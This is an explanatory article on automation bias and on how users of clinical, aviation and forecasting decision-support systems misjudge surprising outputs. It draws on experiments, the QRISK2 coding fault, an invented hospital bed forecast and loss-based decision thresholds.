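# Automation bias and the habit of blaming faults for surprising decision-support outputs

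## What a surprising output is and where it can come from

A decision-support system is software that gives a forecast, score, alert or recommendation to a person who still makes the decision. The first computer-based ones in medicine date from the 1970s. According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, they took a lot of time to use and were rarely used outside academic settings. Doctors, pilots and power-plant operators now work with decision-support systems daily. People who use these systems make two opposite mistakes. They accept wrong outputs that look normal, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They also blame strange outputs on bad data or a wrong setting, without asking whether the system's assumptions are wrong.

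The person's role as decision-maker also matters in law. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, a health professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation and must not rely primarily on the recommendation.

Decision-support outputs include alerts, scores and forecasts. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals use its second version. QRISK2 scores a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and family doctors in England have used it to help decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by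 forecasting A&E admissions* describes software that predicts emergency admissions three weeks ahead from past trends, season, weather and public holidays. The forecast is broken down by age so that staff can plan children's beds, for example. The UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* reports that 50 NHS organisations use the tool.

### Surprise, error and fault

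An output is surprising when it falls outside the range its user or analyst expected, whether or not it is correct. Surprise therefore depends on the expectation as well as the output, so a number that surprises one doctor may look ordinary to another.

Peng and Parker (2021), in *Perspective on Data Science*, draw a triangle whose corners are the truth about the world, the output the analyst expected, and the output she got. She generally cannot see the truth, so she has to reason from the gap between the other two. In their example, an analyst puts one pollution sensor in a city, takes 24 hourly readings and averages them. The US daily standard for fine particles is 35 micrograms per cubic metre, so she expects something below that. She stops to find out why if the average is 65, but is inclined to carry on if it is 20, even though the sensor may be somewhere little air reaches, or the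 import software may have discarded the high readings as implausible.

The width of the expected range is a matter of judgement. Peng and Parker cite the statistician John Tukey, who held that probability theory alone could never settle where to draw the line between an ordinary data point and a wild one. They also point out that someone who understands little about a subject has vague expectations, so little in the data will surprise her.

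A surprising output may be correct, and even a wrong one can come from a system with no fault. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the sepsis alert on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model ranked patients by risk fairly well, but a low share of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, at one threshold, 14.5% of the patients the model flagged went on to develop sepsis. Counted by prediction rather than by patient, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The rarity of sepsis can explain this without any software defect, because even a decent test for a rare condition flags mostly people who don't have it.

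A fault is narrower. It is a defect in input data, configuration, code or instrument that someone can repair without changing what the model assumes about the world. Configuration means the settings, versions, units and file links used to run a system. Faults can go a long time without surprising anyone. In April 2016 TPP, which makes the patient-record system SystmOne, found errors in the mapping of medical codes between its records and its built-in QRISK2 calculator. Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, that scores might have been inaccurate since 2009. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand had avoided the error. The title of Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the upper estimate of the number affected, and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, MHRA (2016),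 confirmed that scores could have been too high or too low. Geddes described the average gap between old and recalculated scores as relatively small. The gap mattered mainly for patients whom it moved across a treatment threshold. The errors may have lasted seven years because a slightly wrong risk score looks like any other.

### An invented hospital, and five sources of surprise

Consider an invented hospital that forecasts how many of its beds will be occupied. Its software multiplies two figures, 26 admissions a day and an average stay of 5 days:

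26 × 5 = 130 occupied beds.

If everyone stays five days, then on any given day the hospital holds the 26 people who arrived on each of the last five days, counting that day. If stays vary but still average five days, the average number present is the same, provided that arrivals and stays hold steady. In general, the average number of people present equals the rate at which they arrive times their average stay, a relation queueing theorists call Little's law.

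The ward managers of this invented hospital expect about 90 beds. The forecast is 40 beds, or 44%, higher, and nobody yet knows why. There are five places to look for the cause.

1. The input data may be wrong. The admissions file might list some patients twice.
2. The configuration or code may be wrong. The software might be linked to last winter's file, or a programmer might have made a slip in the averaging.
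3. The conceptual model may be wrong, meaning that one of the assumptions behind multiplying these two figures does not hold in this hospital.
4. The managers' expectation may be wrong. Perhaps they have a quieter month in mind.
5. The world may have changed. More people may be falling ill, in which case 130 is correct and the wards are about to fill.

Peng and Parker's analyst, with her reading of 65, had a similar list of possible causes. She might have misunderstood the air-quality standard, the sensor might read high, or she might have dropped the lowest readings before averaging. A smoky day would also belong on the list, though Peng and Parker do not include it. They claim more generally that the cause of an unexpected result can lie in any component of any of the systems involved, and that a misunderstanding of the science is just as likely as a software error. They base this on experience,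 not counts, so "just as likely" is best read as a warning against looking in only one place.

The fifth source overlaps with the third. A change in the world can lead a sound model to produce a high but correct number. It can also make a previously true assumption false, and then the output may not look odd at all. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this could happen in cancer diagnosis: a usually reliable system is given a case unlike those it was trained on but still gives a confident, wrong prediction of low risk, and a busy clinician has no reason to question it.

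### Correct data, correct code, wrong answer

A conceptual model is the set of assumptions about which things matter and how they are related, made before anyone writes equations or code. In the invented hospital, somebody assumed that only admissions and length of stay mattered and that multiplying them would give the number of occupied beds. A programmer can test whether the software multiplies correctly, and a clerk can check whether 26 is the number in the hospital's records, but both tests can pass even when an assumption is wrong. A conceptual model error is a wrong or missing assumption, which correct data and code cannot repair.

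Running the forecast again will not expose the mistake, because the same code on the same data gives 130 every time. Peng and Parker argue that reproducing a data analysis from the same code and data teaches the analyst little, and that a fully reproducible analysis can still be incorrect. They add that the code generally does not record the scientific reasoning that led to it. An analyst who reads every line may therefore miss a mistake made in that reasoning before the code was written.

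The QRISK2 episode includes a similar real case, separate from the coding fault. After the repair, some patients taking statins had a new score below 10%, the level above which English guidance recommends offering the drugs. The calculator now worked, and the cholesterol readings could be accurate. But the statins had lowered the cholesterol, so doctors could not tell from the score whether the patient would be at high risk without them. Geddes's letter suggested telling such patients that nobody knew what their untreated score would be. QRISK2 is also unsuitable for people with type 1 diabetes or people over 85, however carefully their data are entered. The letter reminded doctors not to use it for these patients and to regard them as high-risk without any calculation.

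A good match with past observations gives only limited protection against wrong predictions. Modellers usually calibrate a model, which means adjusting its parameters until its outputs match past observations, but two models with different assumptions can both match them. Suppose a clinic saw 100 patients a week last year and sees 110 this year. One analyst assumes that the weekly number rises by 10 each year, and another assumes that it rises by 10% each year. Both models match the record exactly, but ten years after the first count, the first gives 200 patients a week and the second 259. These are rival models, meaning that they fit the same existing data but are built on different assumptions.

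### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself, and to discount evidence that contradicts the output. The idea came out of aviation in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes four years of work on it by her group at the University of Illinois at Chicago and the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. Airlines were automating cockpits to reduce human error, but the two researchers suspected that the new aids would also create opportunities for a new kind of error. They and others went on to test this in simulators.

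Skitka distinguished two such errors. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no warning sounds, though the altimeter shows the drift. An error of commission is following a wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when a pilot obeys an automated checklist and shuts down the engine that is not on fire. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both errors among its participants, who overlooked prescribing mistakes that the software failed to flag and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong.

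An error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that a pilot who follows a bad instruction with nothing to contradict it has made a mistake but shown no bias. They would also excuse an operator with an unreasonable workload. They divide the remaining cases into people who never looked at the contrary evidence and people who saw it but deferred to the machine. Anyone reviewing how a colleague handled an output needs this distinction, because negligence and misplaced trust call for different remedies. The FDA warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to weigh other information.

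### How one person makes both mistakes

The same working rule can lead a person both to accept too much and to blame faults too readily. She compares each output with what she expected, moves on if it fits, and looks for something broken if it doesn't. In the pollution sensor example, she would record a reading of 20 from a badly placed sensor and, on a day of real smoke, send a working sensor for repair. In the invented hospital, a forecast of 92 beds would have gone straight into the staffing plan without anyone opening the admissions file.

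A fault explanation, the claim that a fault caused a surprising output, often protects trust in the model, though it can look like healthy distrust of software. Someone who says "the data must be bad" rejects one output but still trusts the system that produced it. By contrast, people with what psychologists call algorithm aversion, as Jovchevski and colleagues describe them, see a system err and then avoid or override it even where it outperforms human judgement. For example, a manager who blames bad data for a surprising bed forecast has the file cleaned and believes next week's forecast, while a manager with algorithm aversion stops using the forecasts.

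The evidence that the same person both over-relies on a system and blames faults for its surprising outputs is indirect. Jovchevski and colleagues note that unwarranted reliance and unwarranted rejection coexist, but they are describing the research as a whole, and the two could occur in different people. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes selective adherence, a tendency to rely on automated decisions when they match the user's stereotypes. This is closer evidence because acceptance depends on fit with prior belief, but it doesn't show that people who reject an output also blame a fault. Peng and Parker suggest why they might. An analyst who does not know how pollution data are collected will tend to blame the software for a high reading because software is what she knows best. Users can easily overlook a conceptual model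 in the same way, since most have never seen it written down.

It is still reasonable to suspect a fault first. The QRISK2 errors were a fault, and new code mappings fixed them. Data and settings are also usually quicker to check than assumptions, and an analyst who re-examined her whole model after every odd number would have too little time to finish a forecast. The staff of the invented hospital should therefore check the admissions file and the settings when they see 130. If they find nothing and somebody proposes looking again, it is harder to know whether a fault is still a reasonable guess.

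## Noticing that an output needs questioning

The managers of the invented hospital could hardly miss a forecast of 130 beds, but a smaller error would have been easy to overlook. If the admissions file had listed one patient a day twice, with an average stay of five days, the duplicates would have added five beds and raised the forecast from 90 to 95.

Psychologists study this kind of lapse by giving people an aid that is usually right, making it fail now and then, and counting how many failures people catch.

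### Students and pilots with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), it was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's NASA report describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. The map and gauges produced 100 such events in all.

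Half of the students had only the map and gauges. The other half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid made mistakes, and said that the map and gauges were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent, and on six others it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. These are the averages per student:

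| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events: correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce: missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 wrong instructions: followed | 3.92 | no instructions given |
| All 100 events: correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, and students without it missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. Everything they needed to catch the mistakes was on the same screen, and they knew which source to believe. (Skitka's discussion puts their accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but 2.44 misses in six works out at 59%.)

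The aided students still did better overall because the aid helped with the ordinary events, so a hospital could be right to keep a system that makes its staff miss some things. That depends on how often the system fails. Accuracy on ordinary events was about 94% with the aid and 82% without it, but on the 12 events where the aid failed, it was about 47% with the aid and 99% without. If those percentages stayed the same for a less reliable aid, the advantage would disappear once the aid failed on roughly one event in five. This figure is rough because people might become warier of a worse aid, and because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as a catch, even pressing the wrong button.

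Pilots may take a simulator more seriously than students do. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick reported an experiment on pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system displayed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

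Pilots in the experiment also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that were not there. When someone later reviews how a colleague handled an output, the colleague may therefore sincerely but wrongly say that she checked the other indicators. A system log, or a note she made at the time, is better evidence than her memory.

Jovchevski and colleagues recount an earlier simulator study in which 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the wrong engine. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Automation may therefore account for the 50-percentage-point difference, but some pilots would have made the mistake without it.

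### Doctors with wrong advice from AI

Recent experiments have mostly used doctors. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, each with a suggestion attributed to AI. In a set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Jovchevski and colleagues warn against concluding that experience protects people in general, because experienced pilots in the 1998 study missed more unannounced problems than inexperienced ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls the loss of accuracy in such reading experiments sharp, but says that simulated readings can suggest a hypothesis, not establish it.

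With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the radiologists had far more chances to become suspicious than Skitka's students did. But a high error rate makes people wary only if they find out which suggestions were wrong, and in ordinary practice they may not find out for months, if ever.

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training helps. Their 44 doctors in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Assessors scored the diagnoses, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors averaged 84.9%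 with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would have been about 23 points on the three cases with flawed advice. The doctors were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice left the doctors worse off than no advice would have.

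A stricter test establishes what each person would have decided alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. The researchers counted automation bias only when an expert had been right the first time and changed to a wrong answer after bad advice. The rate was about 7%, and they cite a range of 6% to 11% from earlier medical studies. This is much lower than Skitka's 65%, probably in part because the measure leaves out everyone who would have been wrong anyway. Overall, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

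### Why people miss the contradiction

One explanation is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of both novices and experts, and simple practice did not prevent it. But there is only weak evidence that people with one task and no interruptions catch most errors, as they would if attention were the full explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that, unexpectedly, harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to either type of error. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review that found automation bias among people who were only reading heart traces or scans. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make bias more frequent, but wrong answers given under time pressure were further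 from the truth.

Another explanation is that checking takes effort, so people use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information. Mosier and colleagues built this view into their definition of automation bias. If this explanation is right, people will check more when checking is easy. A bed manager who has to request last week's ward counts from another department will probably accept the forecast more often than if the counts appear next to it.

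The third explanation is deference: people see the contrary evidence and still give the machine more authority. If this is right, people will follow wrong advice even when the contradiction is in plain view, and those who rate the system most highly will follow it most. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how Skitka's group tried to reconcile this with the effort explanation. In an early study where all the information was easy to see, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance. The group thought that vigilance and effort mattered more where information was harder to obtain. Both explanations may therefore be right, depending on how accessible the information is.

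The 1999 experiment offers mixed support for deference. On average, the students thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. They also knew that the gauges were never wrong, so exaggerated belief in the aid's accuracy can't explain why they followed it. But students who thought that it gave more bad instructions did follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka describes this relationship the other way round in her text, but her table supports this reading.

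Following wrong instructions correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with agreeing that the aid let students hand over responsibility for the gauges and map. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task, and Aviation Today reports that Skitka's team thought sharing one with a computer could have the same effect. However, the students filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have adopted this view of the aid to explain what they had already done.

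People rely less on a system when they see it fail, but the adjustment can be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the observed success rates, that chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20, although participants may also have doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool. Failures on easy diagrams, which the researchers expected to be more alarming, did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

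Reviewers can have difficulty telling these explanations apart. Someone may look straight at a contradicting number without taking it in, and a log would still record that as a check.

### Studies that found no bias

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is uncertain, because their list of nine includes one study twice and their breakdown of it adds up to ten, but the results still appear to vary with who took part and what they were asked to do. Five of the studies that found bias recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and earned more by working fast. Two others used people with relevant training but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. Where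 experts did tasks from their own jobs, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four remaining studies found none.

Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no reason to check. That is plausible, but experts differ from online workers in both knowledge and motivation, and the comparison can't separate the two. A lack of motivation also doesn't explain why pilots, radiologists and doctors followed wrong advice on tasks close to their work. Their cases were simulated, and a doctor might take more care with a real patient. But real stakes don't always prevent the error. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries fired on a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong, but still followed its classification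 of the aircraft as threats.

It may also matter whether people feel accountable for their performance. In the 1998 pilot study, Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers only found this when they analysed the data afterwards, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

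Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Other users rightly reject wrong scores. Simply telling people to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but also to discount more correct ones.

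### Warnings, second readers and confidence cues

The obvious remedies have a poor record. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Adding a second person didn't help, even though both were responsible for monitoring. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction didn't help either, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify. The only measure that helped was training that described the two types of error and explained how people come to make them. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

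This difference makes sense because the user has something to check at a particular moment only when the system gives an instruction. A student who resolves to verify every instruction still has no cue to look at the gauges between instructions. Likewise, when a sepsis alert misses a patient, the system gives the clinician no cue to check that patient.

A warning may also change where people look without making them look longer. *Check the box!* measured this in an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI support. In the first task, people warned about system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on one level of the applicant information, compared with 234 seconds for those not warned. But the warned group spent longer on the detailed pages, 74 seconds against 48, and clicked more often there. Behaviour varied so much within each group that the averages are only a rough guide.

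Another approach is to show how likely each output is to be right. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, as Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, found more bias when users lacked this information for each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in its recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a percentage and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged the output of three language models from different families to produce these case ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

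The true gain could therefore be very small or quite large. The physicians received both cues together, so either cue could have produced the gain. The light is also one more automated output. If the three models share a mistake, the doctor sees green beside a wrong answer and has even less reason to check.

Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether an output needs questioning, since feeling certain after seeing it doesn't mean they have checked it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. Rosbach and colleagues found something similar: pathologists who were confident when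 working alone relied less on the AI, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more.

### Writing down an expectation first

A user can avoid some of these problems by writing down, before she sees the output, the range she would accept without question and her reason for it. If the number falls outside that range, she marks it as surprising, even if she can already think of an explanation.

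In the invented hospital, a manager might write, "I expect 80 to 100 occupied beds on Monday because about 90 were full at this time last month." A forecast of 130 would then be 30 beds above the top of her range. A colleague could test her reasoning by checking whether this month resembles last month. Without the note, she might later misremember her estimate as "a hundred or so", much as the pilots recalled cues that were never there.

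The same comparison might have helped in a real accident. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that pilots of modern aircraft must above all check that their displays agree with each other and with what should be happening. She quotes an account of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a different mode, in which the same setting, −33, commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At 145 knots, for example, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet a minute. A pilot who had worked that out in advance could have compared it with the actual rate, which was nearly four times as high.

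The narrower the range of expected values, the more forecasts staff will have to check. Suppose a hospital has between 80 and 100 occupied beds on nine comparable days out of ten. Even a perfect daily forecast would fall outside that range about 36 times a year. A range wide enough to cover 49 days in 50 would reduce this to about seven, but larger errors would go unnoticed. If the first checks take ten minutes, the narrower range is probably worth using. Neither range would catch a forecast of 95 that should have been 90.

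The expectation also has to come from somewhere other than the system. A manager who bases her range on last week's forecast will repeat any error in it, so a count of patients on the wards is a better starting point. Similarly, with the QRISK2 fault, a doctor who had learned from the calculator what a normal score looked like would have had little reason to find its later scores odd.

Tests of having people form a view before they see an AI's recommendation have been fairly encouraging. Ziadeh and Knoche cite evidence that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation first, and three studies in which people who formed a hypothesis first used AI more appropriately and could make more accurate decisions. Writing down an expected range and a reason beforehand extends that finding to forecasts and scores. Blind analysis, in which researchers hide a result from themselves until they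 have settled their method, takes the idea further.

Committing to a number first has a cost, because people may cling to it. Researchers measure this with the "weight of advice", which compares how far someone moved with how far the advice was from her first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If she first estimates 90, sees a forecast of 130 and settles on 102, she has moved 12 of the 40 units toward the forecast, so the weight is 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the average weight was about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be reasonable for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. General practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk averaged about 0.54. So people who decide first may give good advice too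 little weight, though not in every setting.

When a forecast is surprising, averaging it with the expected number is a poor response, however the two are weighted. If the file lists patients twice, the right number may be close to 90, and if more people are falling ill, it may be 130. A plan for 102 beds fits neither case and makes the disagreement look settled. The written range is meant to prompt an investigation, so the manager should keep both numbers until she knows why they differ.

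Deciding first also takes time, which the software was often meant to save. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% and detected more cancers than standard reading. Asking radiologists to record a full opinion on every scan beforehand would probably undo some of that saving. Giving a quick range for one daily bed forecast takes much less time.

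Long use of a system may also weaken the knowledge people need to set a good range. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which doctors began routinely using AI to find growths called adenomas. When they later worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before routine AI use began. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. But if bed managers lost their knowledge of the wards in the same way, their ranges would become so wide that almost any forecast would fall within them.

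## Deciding what to do while the cause is unknown

On a Friday, the invented hospital gets a forecast that it will need 130 beds the following Monday. To open 40 extra beds, it must book agency nurses by four o'clock that afternoon, and the cause may still be unknown by then. The managers can follow the forecast and open the beds, ignore it and plan for the usual 90, delay the decision while someone checks, or hedge, for example by paying nurses to be on call.

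Whether the forecast is probably wrong depends only on the evidence, but whether to act as if it were wrong also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Someone who hears a smoke alarm at breakfast usually suspects burnt toast, but still goes to look.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose that either 130 or the usual 90 is right, and let p be the probability that the forecast of 130 is wrong. In the invented hospital, opening 40 beds that nobody needs wastes £40,000. Being 40 beds short costs £120,000 in cancelled operations, emergency staffing and harm to patients who wait. Working in thousands, opening the beds loses 40 if the forecast is wrong and nothing if it is right, so the average loss is p × 40. Planning for 90 loses 120 if the forecast is right, so the average loss is (1 − p) × 120. The managers should therefore follow the forecast if

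(1 − p) × loss from ignoring a correct output > p × loss from following a wrong one.

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p < loss from ignoring ÷ (loss from ignoring + loss from following) = 120 ÷ 160 = 0.75.

If p is 0.6, the forecast is more likely wrong than right, but opening the beds still has the lower average loss, 24 against 48. The managers should plan for 90 only when p passes 0.75.

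The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 0.5 if they are equal and 0.9 if ignoring a correct output is nine times as bad as following a wrong one. A threshold is useful because people can rarely put an exact figure on p. If the threshold is 0.9 and the managers agree that p is between 0.4 and 0.7, they can book the nurses without settling on a figure.

The probability p has to cover conceptual model errors as well as faults, because either can make the forecast wrong. If the managers think there is a 60% chance that a fault has inflated the number and a further 10% chance that a bad assumption has, p is 0.7. A manager who considers only faults will trust the forecast too much once she has ruled them out.

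Hedging by opening 20 beds would not help if losses rise in proportion to the number of beds. The average loss would always fall halfway between those of the other two choices, so one of them would be at least as good. A hedge works when a cheap step gives much of the protection. Suppose that nurses on call cost 10 if nobody needs them, and that if the forecast is right, the delay in getting them to the wards brings the loss to 40:

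| Choice | Loss if forecast is right | Loss if forecast is wrong | Average loss, p = 0.3 | Average loss, p = 0.6 | Average loss, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 40 beds | 0 | 40 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Plan for 90 | 120 | 0 | 84 | 48 | 12 |
| Nurses on call | 40 | 10 | 31 | 22 | 13 |

With these numbers, putting nurses on call is the best choice when p is between about 0.57 and 0.89. It lets the hospital run either 90 beds or 130, which a compromise plan for 102 beds does not.

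The managers lose nothing by waiting until four o'clock. Waiting longer has the same effect as ignoring the forecast, even if nobody intends that. If the agency would extend the deadline for a fee, the managers could compare the fee with the average loss from their best current choice. At p = 0.6 that loss is 22, so a check that was certain to settle the question would be worth up to 22, and a less reliable check would be worth less.

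These calculations put money and harm to patients on one scale, and reasonable people will disagree about how to convert one into the other. They also assume that the hospital can absorb a bad result. But estimating the two losses, even roughly, is better than acting on the most likely diagnosis alone.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

People can sometimes respond well to a wrong output without knowing what caused it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 using administrative records. It predicts whether the county will later remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again, and displays the highest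 score for any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law, which left 27,575 records, one for each child in 11,802 reports.

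Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those where the label was wrong. They therefore overrode wrong labels modestly more often than labels overall, but still followed most of the wrong ones. However, investigating a family is not necessarily a mistake when the label is wrong, because the score is only one of the things workers should consider.

The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

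There was much less sign of correction when scores were too high, except at the top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing errors in Maryland that found the reverse. Judges tended to discount recommended sentences that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. So an organisation can't assume its staff will catch errors equally well in both directions.

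The hotline workers had information besides the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool didn't display its inputs, and the researchers were unsure whether showing them would have helped. Workers might have spotted the false zeros, or trusted the summary and stopped reading the original records.

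Because the study looked back at real decisions, it can't show which of these advantages mattered. Most wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. The correct score came largely from records that the workers could read, so a worker who ignored the tool completely would appear to be correcting its errors.

Workers do not seem to have ignored the tool completely. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before they had the tool and 71% afterwards. But with the tool, they investigated these cases about equally often however low the displayed score was. If the displayed scores had influenced their decisions, very low ones should have led to fewer investigations. Large errors were rare, so the lack of a difference may be due to chance. Alternatively, having a score may have prompted workers to read the records more closely.

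### Replacing the forecast with one's own number

A bed manager could also change the forecast, for example from 130 to 100. Companies do this routinely with sales forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer, along with what the companies went on to sell. Software produced each forecast, and staff then met to discuss promotions, weather, stock and other news, and adjusted about 19% of the numbers. These are the average errors as a percentage of actual sales, leaving out the most extreme cases:

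| Adjusted forecasts | Error of the software's forecast | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |

On average, lowering a forecast made it more accurate, while raising it made it less accurate. The manufacturers' upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad adjustments must have pushed up the average. At the retailer, upward adjustments doubled even the median error, and about half of them were in the wrong direction. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the research, also concludes that raising forecasts was much less likely to improve them, and attributes this to a general bias towards optimism.

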